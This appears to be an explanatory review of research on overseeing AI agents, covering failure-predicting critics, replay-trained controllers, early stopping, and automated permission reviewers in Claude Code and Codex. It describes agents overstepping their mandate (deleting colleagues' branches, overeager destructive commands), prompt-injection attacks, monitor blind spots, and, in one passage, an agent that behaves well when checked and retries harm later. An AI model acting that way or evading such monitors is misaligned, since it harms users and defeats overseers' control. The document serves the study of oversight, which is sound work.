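An intervention can rescue a task that would have failed or disrupt one that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured both effects by running the same tasks with and without a critic. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the critic, r the share of those failures that the critic rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. Out of all tasks, the critic rescues p·r and spoils (1 − p)·d, so

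change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive when p·r is larger than d − p·d, or p(r + d) > d. The break-even failure rate is therefore

p = d/(r + d),

and the critic improves only those agents that fail more often than this.

Because r is a share of failures and d is a share of successes, similar rates can produce quite different counts. On one set of 100 questions, an agent built on the small open model Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly by itself. The critic rescued seven of the 42 failures (17%) and spoiled 11 of the 58 successes (19%), leaving 54 right answers. The agent's 42% failure rate was below the break-even rate of about 53%.

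The formula measures capability but not protection from harm. For example, it gives no credit to a critic that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files but leaves the task unfinished.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as the critic, using 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labelled with its run's final outcome. On new tasks the critic reached an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that the critic gives a higher failure score to a random failing case than to a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

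When the critic put the probability of failure above 60%, it intervened in one of two ways. *Rollback* undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. *Append* kept the action but added a warning that the critic expected failure. The critic could intervene up to three times per task. The researchers tested both methods with and without a statistical correction to the critic's probabilities, for a total of four settings. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, for the best and worst of the four.

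| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success without critic | Best setting | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 | −7.3 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.7 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −26.0 | −29.3 |
| GAIA (research with web and other tools) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.4 |
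| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

The large losses with MiniMax far exceed what chance would explain. The smaller GAIA losses are uncertain because that test had only 30 tasks. The 2.8-point gain on ALFWorld was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but the experiment could reliably detect only effects of four points or more.

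Before the full ALFWorld test, the researchers ran a pilot on 50 tasks with Qwen. They estimated p at 89%, r at 12% and d at 56%. Since p is above the break-even rate of 0.56/0.68, or 82%, the critic should help. The predicted gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. Rollback raised success in the pilot by 4.7 points, but this doesn't test the formula, because the prediction was calculated from the same outcomes.

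In the full run of 202 tasks, Qwen failed 94.2% without the critic. At that failure rate, the pilot's r and d imply that the critic would add about eight points. The best setting, a warning with uncorrected probabilities, gained only 2.8 points, and rollback gained at most 2.1.

If an agent rarely succeeds, a pilot will include few successes from which to estimate d. The pilot's percentages are consistent with 150 runs, 16 of which succeeded without the critic. Nine of those 16 failed with it. With so few successes, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

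The totals that Vasudev and colleagues publish for HotpotQA and GAIA don't establish the rescue and disruption rates either. They list 61 rescues and 62 disruptions for MiniMax, which would leave its success rate almost unchanged, but that rate fell by at least 26 points. The success rates in the table are better evidence than the estimates of r and d for each model.

### How a warning spoils a right answer

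In every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues analysed, the critic interrupted the agent at the very start, when it would otherwise have succeeded almost immediately. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but after the critic intervened, the agent began a search, which led to further interventions, and it ran out of steps without answering. On HotpotQA, the share of tasks in which MiniMax gave no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

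Forbidding early interventions helped slightly on one benchmark but removed the critic's benefit on another. With Qwen on HotpotQA, success was 57% without a critic, 51% with the critic at its usual threshold, and 53% when rollback was allowed only after the fifth step. On ALFWorld, where the critic had helped, success was 4.3% with late rollbacks and 5.8% with late warnings, no better than without the critic.

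Other adjustments to the critic also failed to help on HotpotQA. Qwen did worse with the critic than without it at every threshold from 0.4 to 0.9. Intervening at random moments as often as the critic did gave 49% success, so using an accurate critic to choose the moments added only about two percentage points. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than one with 0.6 billion.

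Even if a perfect predictor had limited interventions to runs that were going to fail, the success rate would have risen by 4 to 8 percentage points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points. But this requires twice the computing power and a reliable way to choose. A language model that compared the final answers chose correctly only 51.7% of the time. Running tasks twice is more promising for software, where tests can often show which result works.

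### What a high accuracy score can hide

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that when researchers pool runs from many tasks, a predictor can get a high AUROC just by identifying the hard tasks. Suppose an agent fails 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. A predictor based only on which half a task belongs to has an AUROC of 0.90, but it can't distinguish successful runs from failed ones on the same task. The critic's AUROC of 0.94 came from only 21 different test tasks, so task difficulty could account for much of it.

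How to fix a failure also depends on its cause. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) argues that a prediction of failure can guide the choice between stopping, restarting and switching models only if it explains why the run is likely to fail. A second attempt may succeed if the agent was unlucky, but will probably fail if the task is too hard for the model.

### Equal risk, opposite decisions

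*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a correct estimate of an agent's chance of failing can be the wrong basis for intervening. The overseer in the paper can let the agent continue, hand the task to a stronger model, or quit. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and a handoff subtracts 0.05. In two situations, A and B, the agent has an 82% chance of failing, so continuing has an expected value of 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64.

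In situation A, the stronger model would succeed 90% of the time, so a handoff is worth 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.75. In situation B, the agent has already made a mistake that is hard to undo, and the stronger model would succeed only 10% of the time, so a handoff is worth 0.10 − 0.90 − 0.05 = −0.85. The overseer should hand off in A and quit in B, which averages 0.375 if the two situations are equally common. An overseer that sees only the 82% can't tell them apart, so its best option is to quit in both, which averages 0.

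The *intervention value* is the expected result of intervening minus its cost. Whether to intervene depends on how this value compares with the values of continuing and quitting. The optimal deferral rule makes the same kind of comparison between a system and a human expert.

Recalibrating the failure score can't solve the problem. Recalibration adjusts the scores so that, for example, 70% of the runs with a score of 0.7 really do fail. The usual methods keep the order of the scores, so A and B still share a score. In Zhang and colleagues' data, recalibration cut the average error in the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve decisions based on that confidence. Among situations with a learned failure score above 0.7, handing off was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%.

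### Replaying an agent from a saved state

Training an overseer on intervention value requires knowing what would have happened under each action, while an ordinary log records only the action someone took. Zhang and colleagues obtained the missing outcomes by replaying agents in a simulator:

1. They recorded an agent's run and chose a moment in it.
2. They restored the environment to that moment and checked that every step of the replay matched the original.
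3. From the same moment, they let the agent continue in one copy and handed the task over in another. Quitting was worth 0.
4. They trained a controller to predict the results from what was known at that moment.

The finished controller makes one choice in each situation and doesn't need to replay anything.

In the main experiment, small agents did chores in the ALFWorld simulator, and the simulator's built-in expert planner took over after a handoff. The researchers changed only what the controller learned to predict, keeping its inputs, learning method and threshold search the same. *Regret* here is the average shortfall from the best of the three actions.

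| The controller learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail if it continued | 0.51 |
| The value of continuing | 0.45 |
| Whether a handoff would succeed | 0.12 |
| The value of a handoff | 0.09 |

A controller that predicted the values of both continuing and handing off, and used a different decision rule, reached 0.07.

An expert planner is unusually good at rescuing tasks, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with the handoff going to GPT-5.4 instead.

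| Policy | Handed off | Succeeded | Failed | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Decide by failure risk | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| Decide by learned action values | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% |

The last policy succeeded more often than the risk-based one, with fewer handoffs and fewer failures. The two policies also quit at different moments, so it's unclear from this test how much of the gain came from better handoffs and how much from better-timed quitting.

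The absolute result was still poor. When a failure subtracts as much as a success adds, the new controller had an average net score of 0.02, compared with −0.15 for the risk-based one. Quitting every task at the first opportunity would have scored −0.01. The new controller made much better decisions, but the agent and its rescuer were hardly worth using on these tasks if failures really do that much harm.

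The gains were much smaller on two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention had the model check its own answer. Regret fell by 0.029 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and by 0.019 on HotpotQA, where the difference could be due to chance. To find out why, the researchers replaced the self-check with one that always supplied the right answer. The benefit then rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, so the weakness of the self-check was probably the main limit there. On HotpotQA it rose only from 0.043 to 0.052, which suggests that failure risk was already a reasonable guide.

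Collecting the alternative outcomes took about twice as long as letting the agent continue alone. In a separate test with four possible actions, running only a quarter of the extra replays, chosen where the predictions were most uncertain, gave 92% of the benefit of running all of them.

### Correcting less often

Replay can also show when to leave an agent alone. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, studied agents that receive outdated or missing information about their surroundings. The surrounding software can give the agent an updated description, but this sometimes causes a run to fail that would have succeeded. The researchers continued runs from the same state with and without the update, then trained a program to provide it only when the expected rescues outweighed the harm. They set the program's thresholds to keep the number of healthy runs it spoiled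 within a limit.

Success rose from 70.33% to 73.33% on 300 test episodes, a gain of nine successes. The program did not intervene in any run where the information was correct. Xiao and colleagues inserted the faulty information themselves, at a fixed point in each run, so naturally occurring faults may be harder to recognise.

Agents often fix their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) labelled 1,403 errors by agents that used websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 without help, often within a few steps, so an overseer that corrected every error immediately would intervene needlessly about half the time. Duan and colleagues propose predicting which errors an agent will fix and waiting in those cases. Waiting makes sense when the agent has typed into the wrong field, but not when it is about to send a message to the wrong person.

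### The paired placebo

A restarted agent may succeed on its second attempt by luck, and a careless experimenter would credit the overseer. ReplayRCA, Canale and Soulis's test in a simulated shop's back office, controls for this with a *paired placebo*. The test returns the environment to the moment before a chosen step, then runs the agent five times from the overseer's replacement action and five times from the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. If the agent succeeds four times out of five after the replacement and once out of five after the original action, the overseer scores 60 points, rather than the 80 it would score without the placebo.

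The correction can be large. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps with the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

In the live test, a supervisor could replace one irreversible action per run. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, but the supervisor was not told which. The net score is the average over all 87 runs after subtracting five points for each intervention.

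| Supervisor | Net score | Gain on failing runs, before the charge | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 |

With so few runs, the top two supervisors are indistinguishable, and only three of the ten differences between pairs are statistically significant.

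These supervisors did far less damage than the critic on HotpotQA, perhaps because they proposed a specific action instead of giving a vague warning and intervened only at important moments. The test may also understate the damage, because Canale and Soulis kept a successful run only if the agent succeeded again in at least four of five restarts. This rule excluded 24 of the 65 candidate runs, and these were the fragile ones that a false alarm would be most likely to spoil.

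The net scores also depend on the share of runs that were heading for failure, which was 71% here. False alarms matter more when the agent is more reliable. At the rates in the table, GPT-6 Luna's net score would become negative if fewer than about 3% of runs were heading for failure, because the penalties for needless interruptions would exceed the value of the rescues.

The supervisors could in principle have identified successful runs by recognising the agent instead of judging its work, because Qwen 3.8 Flash produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the failing ones. A supervisor that did this would have raised more false alarms on the other agents' successful runs than on Qwen's, but the supervisors actually raised fewer. The supervisors' ranking also stayed the same without the Qwen runs.

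### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Canale and Soulis had 13 models diagnose the same 62 failed runs after they ended. Each model saw the whole run, knew that it had failed, and could replace any one action. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, but no difference between models was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Four models were tested both at diagnosis and as live supervisors. For three of them, the two scores on the failing runs did not differ detectably. The fourth, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 45.2 points in diagnosis but only 30.6 as a live supervisor, a gap of 14.5 points before rounding (p = 0.002). It was among the better models at diagnosis but the weakest of the five live supervisors.

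GPT-6.1 Sol's live interventions suggest a reason. It tended to step in early, and in 81% of the failing runs it made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order. The other supervisors did this in 41 to 48% of runs and otherwise redid the faulty action. After reading the document, the agent still had to make the decision itself and could repeat its mistake. In diagnosis, however, GPT-6.1 Sol could place its correction exactly where the mistake was. A company that chose a supervisor for its ability to explain past failures could therefore choose badly, although the evidence comes from one model.

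### Stopping and restarting

An overseer can also end a run that looks hopeless, which saves computing power but loses the task if the run would have succeeded. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that early stopping lowers the cost per solved task only if the share of computing cost it saves exceeds the cost of monitoring plus the share of otherwise successful runs it stops.

A more accurate monitor can still raise the cost per solved task. On one set of coding tasks, Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate monitor that Liang and colleagues tested. It saved 16.0% of the agent's computing cost, but its checks cost 44.9% as much as running the agent, and it stopped 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. As a result, the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%. Liang and colleagues' own small monitor was much cheaper. With a GPT-5.6 Luna agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real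 software problems, it lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5% and kept 99% of the successes.

Cost per solved task can also fall while the agent solves far fewer tasks. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the same monitor with the same threshold lowered that cost by 24%, but it stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded, which cut the agent's success rate from 68% to 49%. Successful runs were longer on this benchmark, so the monitor checked each one more times and had more chances to raise a false alarm.

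Other methods also limit this loss. In *BAGEN* (2026), the agent predicts when a task has become impossible. Stopping at that point saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs but lowered success by 1.6 to 4.2 points. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose what share of the runs that would succeed must be allowed to finish, such as 90%, and sets the stopping thresholds to match. Its monitor reads the model's internal activity, which companies selling closed models usually don't give access to.

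A restart can recover some of the lost tasks, especially if it keeps the agent's earlier work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, which solved 66.6% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks. At a loose threshold, the monitor stopped about 39 of every 100 runs. About 23 of these would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. The published rates imply the following results per 100 tasks.

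| After the stop | Rescued | Spoiled | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start again from nothing | 4.6 | 4.4 | 66.8% |
| Start again, with the earlier code changes available | 6.6 | 1.4 | 71.8% |

In the second version, the new run starts without the old conversation but can inspect the earlier changes and use or discard them. Both versions had the same monitor and the same false alarms, so the improvement came entirely from what happened after an alarm. The second version used 44% more tokens than running the agent once, compared with 18% more for starting from nothing.

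Wang and colleagues also tested an older method in which a stronger model inserts advice into a run in progress. It raised a weaker agent's success rate from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered the Qwen3.6-27B agent's from 66.6% to 63.4%. This fits the break-even formula, since the more often an agent succeeds without help, the fewer failures advice can fix and the more successes it can spoil.

### Stronger agents, deliberate harm and actions that cannot be undone

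Most of these agents were much weaker than the best models of 2026. Zhang and colleagues used base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Canale and Soulis chose small models to keep the replays fast. A stronger agent fails less often, which makes it harder for an overseer's benefits to offset its harms. Having fewer failures also makes the overseer harder to test. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, they made 210 attempts and found only three tasks that it failed consistently, none of which passed the restart check.

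The agents in these experiments were also trying to do their tasks, so the rescue rates are weak evidence about protection against deliberate harm. An honest agent that has overlooked a refund policy will usually use it once someone points it out. An agent pursuing a harmful goal could accept the correction and try again later, or behave well whenever it expected a check. It might also complete the assigned task while doing damage elsewhere, and a monitor trained only on task success would learn not to intervene.

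Replay and rollback need an environment that can return to an earlier state. This is practical for a simulated shop or a copy of a code repository, but an agent can't take back an email that has reached a customer. A company could still train and test its overseer on copies and then use it on the real system, if the copies resemble the real work. There, the overseer has to judge an irreversible action before it happens, which is why many coding agents ask for approval of individual commands.

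## Approving the actions of coding agents

Requiring approval for a coding agent's commands prevents harm only if whoever approves them can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write programs and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A single command can delete a colleague's work or send a password to a stranger.

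Users of coding agents can choose between three arrangements. In the first, a person approves every action that crosses a boundary. For example, Codex's default mode lets the agent read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but the agent needs the user's approval to connect to the internet. The software that enforces such limits is called a *sandbox*. In the second, the agent needs no approval and can do whatever the user's account allows. In the third, an automated reviewer approves or rejects the agent's requests in the user's place.

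Users who are asked to approve an agent's actions often turn off some or all of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allow every command that begins with "python", and such commands can do almost anything. For these users, switching to an automated reviewer increases oversight.

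Anthropic's version, *auto mode*, became the default on several plans in August 2026. It is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### One command through auto mode

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning old side versions of the code, and the agent proposes to delete branches on a server that colleagues share. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post of March 2026, describes a real incident like this. In auto mode, the command goes through the following steps:

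1. Claude Code checks the rules that the user or the organisation has written. A "deny" rule blocks a matching command, an "ask" rule sends it to the user, and a narrow "allow" rule lets it run. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as permission for every Python command.
2. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without further review. Most other actions, including this deletion, go to a *classifier*, a language model that decides whether to block them.
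3. The classifier gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the command, the command runs.
4. If the first verdict is to block, the classifier considers the command again and reasons before deciding. The user never mentioned the shared server, so it should block the deletion.
5. The agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. It might delete only the copies on the user's own computer, or ask which branches the user meant.
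6. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

A sufficiently specific request from the user changes the outcome of the fourth step. According to Anthropic's documentation, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history, but explicitly asking it to overwrite that history does. A few rules, such as the one against sending private data to outsiders, apply whatever the user says.

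Anthropic measured the two verdicts on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both verdicts | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but incorrectly treated the user as having consented to it.

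The second verdict greatly reduces false alarms but lets through more dangerous actions. If 50 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, it prevents about 800 false alarms and misses about five more dangerous actions. At half a minute per false alarm, that saves the agent roughly 80 minutes for each additional miss, which is not worth it if the miss is a deleted database. But using the first verdict alone would also bring back the manual requests. At its false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent doing only harmless work would reach the 20 blocks that trigger them after about 235 actions. With the second verdict, the rate is 0.4%, and reaching 20 blocks would take about 5,000 actions.

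In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, which keeps the disruption rate low. If each false alarm ended the session instead, a session of 500 harmless actions would have only a 13% chance of finishing, even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic withholds these so that neither the agent's arguments nor text planted by an attacker can sway the decision. This also removes useful context. For example, if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job number, the classifier can't check whose job it is. Even so, Anthropic found that the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the output.

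### The same command through Codex

Codex makes the same decision differently. Its default sandbox has no internet access, so a command to delete branches on a shared server can't run without approval. If the user has turned on Auto-review, a second Codex agent reviews the request. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, this reviewer receives the output of earlier commands and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up, but rarely does.

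When the reviewer denies an action, the agent must find a materially safer option or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but the reviewer may still refuse it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agents took 9,280 of them within the sandbox. Of the other 720, the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask in three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three. OpenAI estimates that, in general, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often.

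The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is at best a rough estimate of its false-alarm rate, because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

Trębacz and colleagues measured misses mostly on artificial cases. The reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of actions caused by *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The 0.7% figure covers only running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading to outsiders. The reviewer missed 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, although Trębacz and colleagues thought most of the additional missed actions were not serious enough to block.

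OpenAI also advises users to change the sandbox if too many harmless actions need review, for instance by adding a scratch folder where the agent may write. This reduces the number of reviews without making the reviewer more lenient.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, and an attentive user would approve those too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but a plan also leaves more room for disagreement than a single command.

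An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once per session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This pattern fits *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading what they approve. However, testers who got through 50 requests may have been faster clickers from the start, which could explain part of the decline.

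The testers would have added almost nothing to auto mode as a second check. Auto mode and a tester both stopped 137 of the commands, auto mode alone stopped 800, a tester alone stopped six, and neither stopped the other 110. Blocking every command that either one rejected would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Developers may be more careful with their own code than the testers were, because the testers had no project of their own at risk. The 89% was also reported without a false-alarm rate for the same sessions. The 0.4% false-alarm rate reported in March came from other data and an earlier version of auto mode.

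Anthropic's other comparisons come from ordinary use, in which people or their employers chose the mode.

| Measure | Manual approval | Auto mode | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous commands stopped | 13.6% | 89% | Experiment |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested | 6.3% | 2.4% | Self-selected users |
| Code submissions | Baseline | About 25% more | Self-selected users |

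The second row covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A language model graded the harm. The percentages depend on how many sessions the system flags in each mode. If it flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would be harmful, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage.

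The third row counts pull requests (proposed code changes) among adopters on Team and Enterprise plans. Teams that adopt auto mode may already produce more code or give their agents longer tasks, and the count doesn't measure the quality of the changes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. That figure is a good measure of interruptions, but it doesn't show how much more work gets done.

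Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, also tested the system and found attacks that succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Without the false-alarm rates before and after the change, we can't tell whether the classifier got better at telling harmful actions from safe ones or just became stricter.

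In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the test provides little evidence of what auto mode adds. Codex's Auto-review made a larger difference, cutting the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

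### A test made of ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from tests of auto mode in April. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests vary in how specific they are, how many targets they could cover and how much is at stake. The researchers also placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a similarly named job belongs to someone else.

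Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues emphasise that these rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the two tests measured different things.

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | AmPermBench |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the actions | Employees' real sessions | Written requests in a simulated workplace |
| Dangerous actions | 52 | 142 |
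| Harmless actions | 10,000 of all kinds | 111 that changed something |
| Basis for calling an action dangerous | An employee refused it, or someone flagged it later | It affected a target outside the list of permitted ones |
| Missed | 17% | 81.0% |
| False alarms | 0.4% | 19.8% |

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. Most of an agent's everyday actions are far from any forbidden target, so a low false-alarm rate is easy to achieve on them. In AmPermBench, 56% of the actions that changed something were unsafe, and the safe actions closely resembled the unsafe ones.

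The two sets of actions were also labeled differently. For each request, Ji and colleagues listed the targets the agent was allowed to touch, and a language model compared every action with that list. A human checker agreed with the model on 44 of 50 actions. Anthropic's set of dangerous actions includes only those that somebody noticed, so it may omit the kind of subtle overreach that AmPermBench was built to include.

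Ji and colleagues also counted every action that changed something, including 93 edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. For the 160 actions that the classifier reviewed, the miss rate was 70.3% and the false-alarm rate was 31.9%. These rates describe the classifier's judgment, while the rates for all the actions describe the protection a user gets.

Neither pair weights requests equally, because one request can lead to many actions. Removing stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without those tasks, the overall miss rate would be 64%, which is still high. Some false alarms also occurred when the agent retried restarts that auto mode had already blocked.

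Higher stakes made the classifier stricter but not much better at telling which requests to flag. Its miss rate was 74.7% on higher-stakes requests, compared with 88.1% on lower-stakes ones, but its false-alarm rate was 34.8%, compared with 9.2%.

On whole tasks, auto mode did not detectably reduce the agent's performance. The same agent safely completed 38 tasks (29.7%) without permission checks and 42 (32.8%) in auto mode, a difference that chance could easily produce. The results describe the April 2026 version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since changed. They still show that a reviewer that misses few obviously dangerous commands can miss most of the unsafe ones when the request is vague.

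### Attentive review or habitual clicking

Auto mode did far better than the paid testers, most of whom approved a command they should have stopped. None of these tests compared auto mode with people who had the time and motive to read every command. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for users who approve each action carefully.

Users who consistently review an agent's actions closely before approving them seem to be uncommon. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, the share was still 61%. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents. Developers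 who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review approval requests less closely. However, those who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review.

Reviewers also become more approving with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, and comments per review fell by 22%. In the same repositories, approval of human-written code did not rise. The agents may have improved during that time, which would justify some of the extra approval. The study covers finished code, which people can usually still correct, unlike many of the actions that agents ask permission for.

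In a laboratory study, paying attention to a coding agent's work took programmers time, and their attention soon faded. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers supervise an agent that sometimes produced faulty code that still passed the available checks. Participants fixed 27.8% of these hidden faults in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they missed a fault, they were highly confident in the result 79% of the time.

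An obvious failure made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between.

A better display can speed up oversight without making it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that sets out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

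In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether a reviewer could filter out routine requests and leave a person to decide the doubtful ones. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant. A third group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action before starting.

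| | Approve every action | Model filters first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model referred all seven overreaching actions to participants, so a person had approved every one that went ahead in the second group. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions referred to them. Not every approval was a mistake, since most participants were happy for the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

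Reviewing every request carefully would be slow, even if people could sustain it. At 30 seconds each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's example would take six hours. The evidence supports replacing habitual approval with automated review, more strongly for obviously dangerous commands than for ambiguous ones. It doesn't show that automated review is as good as having a person carefully read a few important actions.

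### Blind spots that agent and reviewer share

An automated reviewer avoids human fatigue but can still make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both use similar models. If the agent deletes a branch because the branch's name suggests that it belongs to the user, a reviewer using a similar model may approve the deletion for the same reason. Anthropic's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, and Ji and colleagues used that model as the agent in April, so the agent and reviewer in their test may have been the same model. The study doesn't establish whether this raised the miss rate.

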